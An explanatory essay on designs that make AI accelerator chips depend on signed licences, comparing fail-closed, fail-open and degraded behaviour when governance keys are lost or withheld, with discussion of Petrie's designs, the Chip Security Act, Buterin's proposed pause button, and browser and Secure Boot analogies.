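# Stop, Run On or Degrade: What AI Chips Should Do When the Keys That Govern Them Are Unavailable

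## How an AI chip can be made to depend on a signature, and why the signature may not come

The chips that train and run large AI models, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, work for anyone who has them. A government that wants to limit their use after sale has export rules, contracts and inspectors, which all act on the owner rather than the chip. Several researchers, and recently a member of the US Congress, have proposed controlling the chip directly, so that it computes only while it holds a current permission from a regulator, a chipmaker or a group of states.

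The permission would carry a digital signature. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and the matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. A chip that stores the public key can therefore recognise a genuine permission no matter who delivers it. Such a chip is a governed chip, and a governance key is a private key whose signature the chip requires before it accepts a permission or a change to its rules. The people or bodies who hold a governance key, or a share of one, are its custodians. They form the signing authority when they act together under their agreed procedure.

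No AI chip is known to run under a mandatory government licence of this kind. But the published designs are detailed enough to show what would happen inside a chip if the signatures stopped arriving.

### One licence, from start-up to halt

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes close to the simplest version possible. It needs no new hardware, only an update to the firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip. Petrie took the basic idea, Offline Licensing, from earlier reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues, and added the step-by-step logic.

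A licence here is a small signed file that the chip reads. It has nothing to do with an export licence, which lets a company ship goods. The file names one chip, carries an ID of its own, and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, which serve as a rough measure of time in use. The cycle then goes like this:

1. The chip starts up, confirms that its manufacturer signed the firmware, and looks in its memory for a licence.
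2. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own, that the licence ID is higher than that of any licence it has already used, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key.
3. If everything passes, the chip stores the licence ID, so that the same file cannot work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it puts out an error message and computes nothing until one arrives.

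Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that lasts a little under eight days.

In this design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever was left on its current licence, because keeping the balance across a shutdown takes rewritable memory that the owner cannot tamper with. A chip could therefore lose several days of permitted work if the power fails during a signing outage. Used licence IDs are safest in one-time fuse memory, but Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each licence burns one bit and the chip has 100, licences would have to average about 18 days each to cover a five-year life, so very short licences may not be practical.

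For chips with no secure memory, Petrie proposes a variant in which the chip generates a new request containing random data each time it starts up, and the regulator signs that request. This stops an owner from reusing old licences. It also prevents the owner from stockpiling licences, so a chip that restarts during an outage stays idle.

An owner worried about outages would want a reserve of unused licences. But Petrie lists stockpiling as an attack, since it lets an owner keep computing after the regulator has halted approvals, and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. With a smaller reserve, a chip runs out of licences sooner, whether the regulator has refused to issue more or an accident has interrupted the supply.

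### Changing the rules, and how many people must agree

Petrie's licence is all or nothing, but more ambitious designs put a ruleset on the chip. These signed rules specify which computations the chip may perform and could, for example, cap the size of a training run. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) described a separate "guarantee processor" that checks what the accelerator does against such rules. The rules have to be changeable because AI and the politics around it move quickly, but the processor accepts an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have approved it. Different kinds of update can need different approvers, and an update can change the conditions for accepting later ones.

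Licences and rule changes can fail separately. If nobody can sign an update, the old ruleset stays in force and chips keep running unless it contains an expiry date. If nobody can sign a licence, a chip of Petrie's type has days or weeks of operation left. That design also has a second governance key, which the manufacturer uses to sign the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so replacing the regulator's key if it is lost requires the manufacturer's signature.

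"Enough stakeholders" usually means a k-of-n scheme, in which any k of n custodians can produce a valid authorisation. Each custodian may have a separate key, with the chip counting valid signatures, or a share of a single key. Petrie similarly suggests that several regulators, or some fraction such as two thirds, should have to sign licences, because an owner who stole the only signing key could issue licences indefinitely.

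The drawback of this protection is that too few custodians may be able or willing to sign. If m of the n custodians are missing or unwilling, the rest can still sign as long as n − m is at least k. The blocking minority, the smallest number of custodians that can prevent a signature, is therefore n − k + 1.

| Scheme | Signers needed | Absences it survives | Blocking minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
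| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

If any k of n custodians can sign a licence, a thief needs k keys to forge one and a blocker needs to withhold n − k + 1. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed group of custodians, raising k makes forgery harder and blocking easier by the same amount. With nine custodians, a two-thirds rule (6-of-9) means that a thief must collect six keys and that any four custodians can halt every chip. The other option Petrie mentions, requiring all the regulators to sign each licence, lets any one of them do so.

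These counts don't give the probability that a scheme will fail, which depends as much on factors like where the custodians work as on k and n. Five custodians with offices in the same building may be little safer than one.

### Four causes, one symptom

Key unavailability means that nobody can produce or deliver a valid signature. It has four main causes, which have little in common except their effect on the chip.

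Custodians can lose their keys. Storage devices fail, buildings burn, and people die without passing on a password. Once a blocking minority of the keys is lost, the remaining custodians can never sign again, and the chips cannot get a valid signature unless they already accept some other key.

Custodians can also have working keys but fail to agree. Suppose three states govern a stock of chips under a 3-of-3 scheme, and one refuses to sign anything more until the ruleset is loosened. The outage might last an afternoon or ten years, and nobody can predict which.

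The signing body may cease to exist because a legislature abolishes the agency or the member states leave the treaty. The keys may survive after nobody has the legal right to use them. A chip cannot check whether a signer has that right, so it would accept a signature from a dismissed official who had kept a copy of the key.

Finally, the signature may be issued but never reach the chip. In Petrie's scheme, the owner collects the device IDs and sends them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The regulator signs, and the chipmaker's servers might distribute the signature. If a chip has no network connection, someone has to bring the signature in from outside as a file. Sanctions, a war or an ordinary server failure can interrupt this process at any point, even while the custodians keep signing as usual.

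Each cause needs a different remedy. If the channel is cut, a courier can deliver the signature on a memory stick. Negotiation can sometimes end a deadlock. If the keys are destroyed, someone must have arranged a backup way into the chip beforehand. A designer would probably want the chip to behave differently in each case, waiting out a short interruption but doing something else if the authority is permanently gone.

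The chip has no basis for doing so. When its meter reaches zero, it checks only whether its memory holds a valid, unused licence, and in all four cases it finds none.

The result is also no in a fifth case, where the signing authority is working normally but has decided to refuse this owner. Petrie's design has no separate command for revoking permission, so a regulator enforces its decisions by not signing. A regulator who learns that an owner's chips have gone missing stops issuing licences for them, and one alarmed by a dangerous new AI system can withhold licences more widely. Any rule that keeps a chip running after its custodians have lost their keys will therefore also keep it running after they have refused to sign, for as long as the rule applies. Most of the disagreement over what these chips should do stems from this problem.

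### Why a signed refusal does not separate the cases

The obvious fix is for the authority to sign its refusals. A chip would then halt when it received a valid refusal, but if it received no message, it would treat that as an accident and keep running.

The proposed rule, under which a refusal stops the chip but silence does not, fails because the owner controls the chip's inputs. The owner runs the building, the network and the machine that passes files to the chip. Encryption can keep the owner from reading or altering a message, but not from dropping it. An owner who expects a refusal will therefore block messages to the chip, which can be done by unplugging a cable, without breaking any security feature. Permissions don't have this problem, because owners want the chip to receive them.

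One could patch the rule by requiring the chip to receive, say every month, a signed statement that no refusal is in force. The owner could not safely withhold the statement, because the chip would stop without it. But that makes the statement a licence, and custodians who lose their keys cannot sign it. Bundling refusals with something the owner wants, such as a firmware improvement, works only as long as the owner needs the next bundle.

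A chip could instead respond to a signed message that the authority is defunct. Owners would gladly deliver this message, but the authority may be unable to sign it. Custodians who have destroyed their keys cannot sign anything, and a deadlocked group may be unable to agree to declare itself defunct. Another body could hold a separate key for this purpose, but that key could release every governed chip from control, and its custodians could also lose it, fight over it or have it stolen.

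Signed refusals may still be useful to people, because a published refusal would show courts, inspectors and other governments that the keys still work and that authorisation is being withheld deliberately. But the chip would still need a fixed instruction for what to do when its authorisation runs out.

### The possible instructions

Suppose a chip's current ruleset allows training runs only up to a certain size, and the chip's authorisation expires without being replaced.

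- If the chip is fail-closed, it stops.
- If it is fail-open, it keeps running, and this can mean two quite different things. It may drop all restrictions, so that the owner can now train models of any size. Or it may keep the last valid rules, so that the old cap holds indefinitely and nobody can raise or lower it.
- Under degraded operation, it keeps running with less freedom than before, typically by falling back on a baseline ruleset, a permanent and restrictive list of permitted uses.

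Petrie's design is fail-closed. Its meter is a dead-man's switch, a mechanism that acts when an expected signal fails to arrive. Designs for a distributed off-switch repeat the licence check at many points across the chip. The two fail-open forms should be given separate names more often. Under the first, an owner gains from every outage and might hope for one or cause one. Under the second, an owner content with the present rules loses nothing in an outage, but one who wants looser rules still needs a signature.

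Some systems need no such instruction. A chip may only have to produce evidence about what it has already done, for instance to show a treaty partner that it was not used in a forbidden training run. Petrie and Aarne note that for this use the enclosure around the hardware need only be tamper-evident, so that nobody could interfere with a large number of chips unnoticed. If the custodians vanish, the chip can keep recording its work under the old rules, but those rules will slowly go out of date.

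Promises about future use are harder to verify. For these, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if someone attacks it. A missing signature would not trigger this response. They also describe a hybrid system in which a chip gets its next licence only after auditors receive evidence of compliant use. This turns verification into licensing, which again raises the question of what the chip should do by default if a licence does not arrive.

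### Where US law stood in December 2026

American legislation has so far dealt only with verification. Sponsors introduced the main bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025 to catch the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. In June 2026, one of them, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga (2026), proposed a full text for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has diverted it. The mechanism could be on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, or a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a server at a known place. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

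The Act does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and nothing in it calls for a chip that depends on a signature. But it does not ban such requirements either, and another clause leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law unchanged.

Under the Chip Security Act, a chip would keep running even if a mechanism could not confirm that it was where it should be. At most, companies would have to report the failure to the Commerce Department, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The final rule may include this reporting duty but does not have to. The duty was mandatory in the version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also points out that the original bill set a 180-day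 deadline for the mechanisms themselves.

Huizenga's text sets no sunset date for its basic requirement, meaning a date on which it would end unless renewed. The yearly reviews of possible improvements end three years after the first one. The Secretary could waive the requirement on grounds that include an undue burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the defence bill, with changes that people familiar with the talks described as minimal. Negotiators had not yet released the final package and neither chamber had voted on it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

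Nvidia, the dominant maker of these chips, has meanwhile acted on its own. Its Fleet Intelligence software was at first optional for customers, and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says its official purpose is managing fleets of chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a customer who fails to comply. None of the reported measures makes a chip's operation depend on a licence.

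The proposal that would do so comes from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, former particle physicist and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Before the Act was introduced, Reuters reported that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. Only the tracking made it into the June 2026 text. In November 2026 Foster told MIT Technology Review that he planned to bring back the startup restriction. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, says a stricter bill in the new year would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. Foster will probably be in the majority by then, since The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) forecasts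 a Democratic speaker of the House in January.

That one-sentence description leaves most details open, including who would sign the licences and how long each would last. "Before a chip could connect" might mean a single check at installation, in which case losing the keys would block only new chips, or a check at every start-up, in which case it would gradually block all chips as they restarted.

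## The case for chips that stop

A start-up check like Foster's would enforce nothing if a chip that failed it started anyway. Most people who want chips to stop when they lack a licence are thinking of stolen or smuggled chips.

### Chips that nobody can find

A government that knows where a chip is and can get into the building can switch it off without cryptography. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the option of unplugging the data centre from its main and backup power. Inspectors could probably confirm this from outside by measuring the site's power draw and finding out what generators it has. An operator could also unplug only the AI chips, watched by cameras or visiting inspectors, so that unrelated computing in the same building could continue. None of these steps needs a governance key, so losing one would not prevent a shutdown.

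Nobody can go to a stolen chip and shut it off without knowing where it is. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a dead-man's switch because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in unknown places, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. The only remaining way to control such chips remotely is to withhold the renewals they need to keep running.

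Chips that stop may also make theft less attractive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "remote enforcement", in which a co-processor on the chip needs a continuing certificate from an outside party. If a batch of chips went missing, that party would end the certificate, and anyone thinking of diverting chips would know this beforehand. The proposal allows either a full stop or a loss of performance, so it supports withholding renewal more clearly than it supports stopping. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the flexHEG series, add that enforcement on the chip could work where ordinary deterrence fails, against terrorists who don't fear punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

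A designer worried about accidents at the signing authority might let chips run for 30 days after their authorisation expires. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would always gain 300,000 chip-days of computing from this grace period, while honest owners would benefit only if the authority broke down. If the chips ran on indefinitely, the smuggler could use them for as long as the hardware lasted, and the licence would bind only owners who were willing to renew it anyway.

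Expiry also makes owners keep their chips up to date. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update every three months or else block the chip, and that the authorities could shorten or lengthen this interval. Without a deadline, an owner who preferred the old ruleset could decline every new one. In the earlier paper on firmware licences, Petrie also warned that a chip could stay open to attack indefinitely if its owner never replaced a flawed firmware release.

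Some buyers might even benefit from chips that stop. Petrie thought chipmakers might be allowed to sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A government is unlikely to allow this unless it believes the chips will stop.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

That belief depends on how hard the stop is to bypass. The 2024 firmware design had a weakness here, because a skilled physical attack on a single point might defeat it. Petrie's 2025 design moves the check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered across the chip. Each block controls some simple job that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or steering data packets left or right. A block works like this:

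1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the job it controls is switched off.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, with a small circuit of its own.
3. Other circuitry on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the signing authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce, and the owner feeds the licences back into the chip.
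5. The block checks that its licence matches its nonce and that the signature fits a public key built into the circuit. If so, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. The allowance falls by one with each operation that the block permits. At zero, that part of the chip halts until another licence arrives.

An owner could reuse a licence only if a new nonce happened to match an earlier one. Petrie puts the chance of that at about 10<sup>−25</sup>, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. (Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, where the paper prints 36 trillion, so the chance is nearer 10<sup>−26</sup>. It makes no practical difference.)

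Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. Petrie wants to reverse this. If one part of an AI chip gives faulty results, the whole computation goes wrong, so somebody who wants a working chip has to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The blocks take up little space. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would occupy roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. The paper's main aim is to resist a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and its more ambitious aim is to resist a state. It reports no prototype, so its case rests on arguments about the design rather than test results.

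The assumptions behind the nonce calculation also imply that machines would have to do the signing. Two licences a day for every block comes to two billion a day for a million chips, or about 23,000 a second, which is too many for a committee of custodians to consider one by one. The machines would sign around the clock from a list of approved chips, and the custodians would control the list. The authority could keep spare keys in a vault, but the working keys would have to be in machines that take requests from outside.

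Petrie also recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip, in case somebody breaks one kind of cryptography. Some blocks would share a secret key with the authority. Others would use no cryptography. The factory would write a long string of secret bits into each of these blocks, and a valid licence would have to contain whichever of those bits the block requested. This would make licences harder to forge, but a chip that needs every kind of block to work also needs every kind of licence. The authority would have to preserve its signing keys and the secret bits for every block, which would take up about 125 gigabytes for a million chips with a hundred such blocks each. If it lost the secret bits, the chips would stop even though the signing keys were safe.

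### One set of signatures for the whole world

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is less concerned with theft. In *d/acc* (January 2025), a blog post named after his programme of "defensive acceleration", he responded to critics in the AI safety community who said that building protective technologies would not be enough if superintelligent AI was only a few years away, and that somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin's first choice was to make people legally liable for harm done with AI. If he became convinced that something more "muscular" was needed, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

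Industrial AI hardware, though not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that let the hardware keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so publishing them once would renew all the hardware in the world, and there would be no practical way to keep one machine running while the others stopped. Any one of the three bodies could start a pause within about a week by declining to sign.

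Buterin made the switch all-or-nothing because he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments normally exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Officials can write exceptions into a legal order to shut down, but not into a signature that works on every machine or none. He also expected that the switch would burden developers little until somebody used it, and that the nuisance of going online each week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to home computers. He has kept to the idea. Basu reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that policymakers should prepare a "pause button" instead.

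Buterin's stop serves a different purpose from Petrie's. It does not help against smuggling, because a stolen chip would receive the weekly signatures like any other chip and keep working. Licences for individual chips do help, and they can also produce a general pause if the authority stops issuing them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call licence renewal a "controllable pause button" for this reason. But an authority that licenses chips individually can keep its friends' chips running through the pause, which Buterin wants to rule out.

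A common signature would be easier to deliver, since anyone could copy it from anywhere. It could also help a chip that restarted midweek, because that week's signatures would already be public. But the chip would need a way to check which week it was, which Buterin does not describe in his short sketch. Without one, its owner could feed it last month's signatures.

The sketch also gives no way to resume if one of the three bodies loses its key, which under a 3-of-3 scheme would stop all the hardware. Buterin wanted a pause of a year or two, but a pause caused by a lost key would have no end date. He called the approach a temporary stopgap, arguing that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer now. The hardware might be obsolete before anybody found a way around the lost key.

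### When someone destroys the keys

Petrie acknowledges the same danger. Petrie's table of attacks on the system outside the chip begins with key deletion. If an attacker permanently destroyed all the keys used to make licences, the chips would be permanently disabled.

Several kinds of attacker might want to make the keys unavailable. A state whose own chips needed no licence could cripple a rival that depended on governed ones. Someone who thought AI development should end might see attacking the keys as the easiest way to end it. A blackmailer could steal one copy, destroy the others and sell the last one back.

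Stopping the chips takes much less work than breaking into them. An attacker might have to defeat ten million blocks to use 10,000 stolen chips with a thousand blocks each, but could stop every governed chip in the world by destroying keys held in only a few places. Under a k-of-n scheme, the attacker would need to destroy only the keys of a blocking minority, along with any backups. Petrie and colleagues guarded against a similar risk in the flexHEG design by keeping the mechanism that disables a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Destroying the licence keys would come close to remotely disabling every governed chip.

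Petrie proposes defending against key deletion with several encrypted backups in different regions, certified hardware security modules, and strict control over who can enter the places that hold the keys. The paper adds a quorum of signers to defend against theft.

Backups protect against loss, but each one is another thing to steal. The added risk depends on what each site holds. Suppose, for illustration, that over some period each site has a 1% chance of being robbed and a separate 1% chance of being destroyed, independently of the other sites.

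| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One site with the only key | 1% | 1% |
| Five sites, each with a full copy | about 5% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five sites, each with one share; any three can sign | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Keeping full copies of the key almost eliminates the risk of losing it but makes theft about five times as likely. Splitting the key into shares makes both loss and theft less likely than with a single key. Backups and a quorum together therefore protect well against fires, floods and dead disks. Encrypting the copies also helps, because a thief then needs a second secret, but the authority has to store and back up that secret too.

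The low figures in the last row depend on the sites failing independently, but an attacker will look for whatever they have in common. If all five use the same model of security module, run the same software or have the same two administrators, one flaw or one bribe may be enough to make them all fail.

Hardware security modules protect keys well against theft because they sign internally, so the keys never have to leave the device. But many modules erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker who only wants to destroy the keys can do so by triggering that response. The authority therefore needs another copy of the keys, which it must also guard.

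Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips, to limit what a thief could do with one stolen key. This could limit sabotage too, since with 20 equal batches, destroying one batch's key would stop only 5% of the chips. But this protection requires different people to keep the keys in different places, because an authority that stored all 20 in the same vaults would lose them together.

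In the 2025 design, a chip whose private key no longer exists cannot be repaired unless the factory included a successor key from the start. The factory builds the public keys into the circuit itself, in a kind of memory called mask ROM, so nobody can give a finished chip a new one. Petrie prefers this to writing the keys in after manufacture, when somebody could enter the wrong key by accident or on purpose. Moving the check into hardware makes the chip harder to break into, but also harder to repair than under the firmware design, which left the manufacturer a way to intervene.

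Owners would then have to buy new chips. Petrie notes that hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones. Theft would be no easier to undo, because whoever copied the key could license every chip in that batch for as long as the chips lasted.

### A few days in hand

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that if a connection breaks, people have time to find another route, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage device. This seems sound. The nonces from one chip come to about 10 kilobytes, so a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to send out roughly a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. The licences then have to travel back the same way. Petrie acknowledges that some secure sites might object to letting any data out.

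A licence of a few days gives less protection against an outage than its length suggests. If licences last a week and owners renew them only when they expire, about a seventh of the chips will stop on the first day of an outage. Owners could avoid this by renewing early, if the authority allowed it, since each new licence adds to a chip's remaining allowance.

Renewing early does not help a chip that loses power, because a restart erases its allowance, even one with weeks left, as it does in the firmware design. Under the firmware design, an owner could at least keep a few unused licences in the chip's memory and load one after the restart. In this design, a random nonce prevents that, so a chip that restarts during a signing outage stops at once.

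Petrie also describes another kind of block, which combines its own ID with a running count instead of a random number. The authority could predict such a block's next few nonces and sign licences for them in advance. But that would bring back the stockpiling that worried Petrie in the firmware paper, and a chip that also contained random-number blocks would still have to wait for licences for those blocks.

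If 1% of chips restarted each day because of crashes, repairs or power faults, about a quarter would be down after 30 days without signatures, regardless of how long their licences had left. A war that cuts the line to the signing authority may also cut the electricity supply, which would force many chips to restart at once. An attacker who could cut both could stop the chips before their licences ran out.

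Longer licences and couriers help only while somebody is still signing licences. Backup keys also require someone with access who is willing and entitled to use them. Petrie leaves the question of how anyone decides to authorise a chip outside the paper's scope, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible signers. If those members can no longer agree to sign, extra copies of the keys will not help. Supporters of fail-closed chips can reply that the chips are meant to stop when a signer refuses, and that some states may join an agreement only because their refusal would have this effect. That reply does not cover an authority that has ceased to exist, in which case the chips would stop and stay stopped without anyone having decided that they should.

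## The case for chips that keep running

Some people would rather have a chip that works whether or not anybody signs, but they have three different chips in mind:

- A chip with no switch has no part that anyone can use to disable it from outside, so it needs no authorisation.
- A chip with lapsing restrictions obeys a ruleset while its authorisation lasts, and afterwards does whatever its owner asks.
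- A chip with frozen rules obeys the last ruleset it installed for as long as the hardware works, and nobody can change those rules without a valid signature.

### No switch at all

Nvidia has made the best-known defence of chips with no switch. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post in early August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

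Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch built for a government is a vulnerability like any other, because hackers and hostile states can try to use it too. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of defence so that no single flaw can shut it down, and a kill switch removes that protection. Nvidia also pointed out that its GPUs run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. As an alternative, it offered optional monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

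Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but kept a way for the government to decrypt communications. Nvidia wrote that researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip and that the government's access undermined users' confidence. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1994, let users block the government's access and still have the encryption. The episode is therefore better evidence that users can bypass an official control than that outsiders will take it over.

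Much of Nvidia's argument concerns secret access, but the licensing designs are public. Petrie and Aarne require that flexHEG contain no backdoor for secret surveillance or control, and that outsiders can check this. Licensing also would not have to cover hospital scanners. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would apply their system only to the most powerful chips relevant to AI.

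The argument about a single point of failure is harder to answer. The thousands of security blocks in Petrie's design prevent one flaw from unlocking a chip, but they all depend on licences from the same authority.

Some buyers worry less about accidents than about an authority deliberately cutting them off. A foreign government could do this in a trade dispute or before a war. Even a location check has caused alarm. Nvidia's early version was optional software that estimated a chip's position from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. TRT World reported that China's top cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that they could. A buyer who distrusts an optional location check has far more reason to distrust a chip that needs a foreign government's permission every week.

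Aarne and Petrie considered having two rival blocs each build protective parts for the other's chips. They thought this would probably not work for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. Another option is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock down if their outputs differ. This would keep either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but a faulty processor from either bloc could stop the chip.

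A chip with no switch avoids all these problems, since it has no keys to lose and nobody can cut off its owner. But nobody can stop it after a smuggler takes it. It could still record its past use, though this helps only if inspectors can get to the record. Nvidia replied that governments have many other tools. The company has since moved partly away from its own alternative, optional tracking software, by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use it.

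### Restrictions that lapse

When restrictions lapse unless renewed, the burden of maintaining them falls on the authority. A regulator can keep a cap on training runs only by continuing to sign renewals, so a regulator that has collapsed cannot bind owners for ever. Legislators sometimes give restrictions an end date for similar reasons. But everybody knows that date in advance, whereas a restriction on a chip can lapse because a renewal message failed to arrive, and the owner can block the message.

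Web browsers ran into the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority revokes the certificate, declaring it invalid before its expiry date. Browsers used to check with the authority's server whether each certificate they received was still valid. They refused to connect if the server reported that it wasn't, but if they got no response, they treated the check as passed, a policy known as soft-fail.

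Browser makers had good reasons for this. The authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down, and a strict browser would have cut people off from thousands of working websites whenever a server failed. Some hotel and airport networks also block all outside traffic until the user has logged in, so the browser couldn't check the certificate on the login page.

Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on the Chrome browser, explained in a 2012 blog post, *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL*, why soft-fail gave almost no protection. A thief with a website's private key can impersonate the site only by getting between the victim and the real site. But a thief in that position can usually also block the browser's query to the certificate authority. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared the check, which works as long as nobody is attacking, to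 a seat belt that snaps in a crash. The check also slowed browsing, since a successful one typically took about 300 milliseconds.

The owner of a governed chip doesn't first have to get into someone else's connection, as Langley's thief did. If authorisations last a week, an owner or smuggler who unplugs a cable will have an unrestricted chip within a week. Lapsing restrictions protect owners against a defunct authority, but they can't constrain an owner who wants to escape them.

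Chrome soon stopped making these online checks by default and began to receive a list of important revocations in advance. Firefox went further in 2025 with CRLite, which packs nearly all the web's revoked certificates into a file small enough to send to every user. In August of that year, Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its service for responding to online checks.

The other change was to make certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages, by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. A stolen certificate now stops working sooner even if the browser never learns of the theft.

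Sending lists in advance would do little for governed chips. It works in browsers because the user wants the list and a thief would have to block it for days or weeks, but a chip's owner can block it for years. Short expiry would work, but only because it makes the chip fail-closed. That is less of a problem on the web, where a website whose certificate authority breaks down can usually get a new certificate from a competitor within minutes. If a chip accepts only one authority's signature, no other authority can step in.

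### Frozen rules on Windows PCs

If a chip's rules are frozen, an owner who blocks every message to it gains much less, because the old cap still applies. Many Windows PCs have been running in roughly this condition since June 2026.

Secure Boot, a feature of PC firmware, checks the signature on each program that tries to load before Windows does. It is meant to keep out bootkits, malicious programs that start so early that antivirus software may never detect them. The firmware keeps a list of what to trust and a list of what to block, and accepts changes to them only if they carry a signature it recognises. The lists are like a ruleset, and Microsoft's signing key is like a governance key.

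The certificates behind this arrangement date from 2011. Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026) reports that the one Microsoft used to authorise changes to the list of refused programs expired on 24 June 2026. The certificate for other companies' startup software followed on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own startup software on 19 October. Since 2024, Microsoft has been installing replacements issued in 2023.

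PCs without the replacement certificates kept working. Microsoft had told owners in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (February 2026) that these machines would start normally, run the same programs and install ordinary Windows updates. It repeated the assurance in July, after the first two certificates had expired. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* describes the same outcome after the October expiry.

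These PCs can no longer receive new protections for the startup process, including new versions of the Windows boot manager (the program that starts Windows), additions to the list of refused programs, and fixes for newly discovered flaws. Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) calls this a "degraded security state", meaning weaker protection rather than fewer permitted uses. It warns that the machines will become more exposed as people find new flaws, and that newer hardware or operating systems may eventually fail to load on them.

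The old rules still apply, including their mistakes. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* points out that a certificate's expiry date has no effect on the startup check, so an old program with a valid signature stays trusted until somebody revokes it. Revocations that Microsoft signed before 24 June still install, but Microsoft can no longer sign new ones with the expired key.

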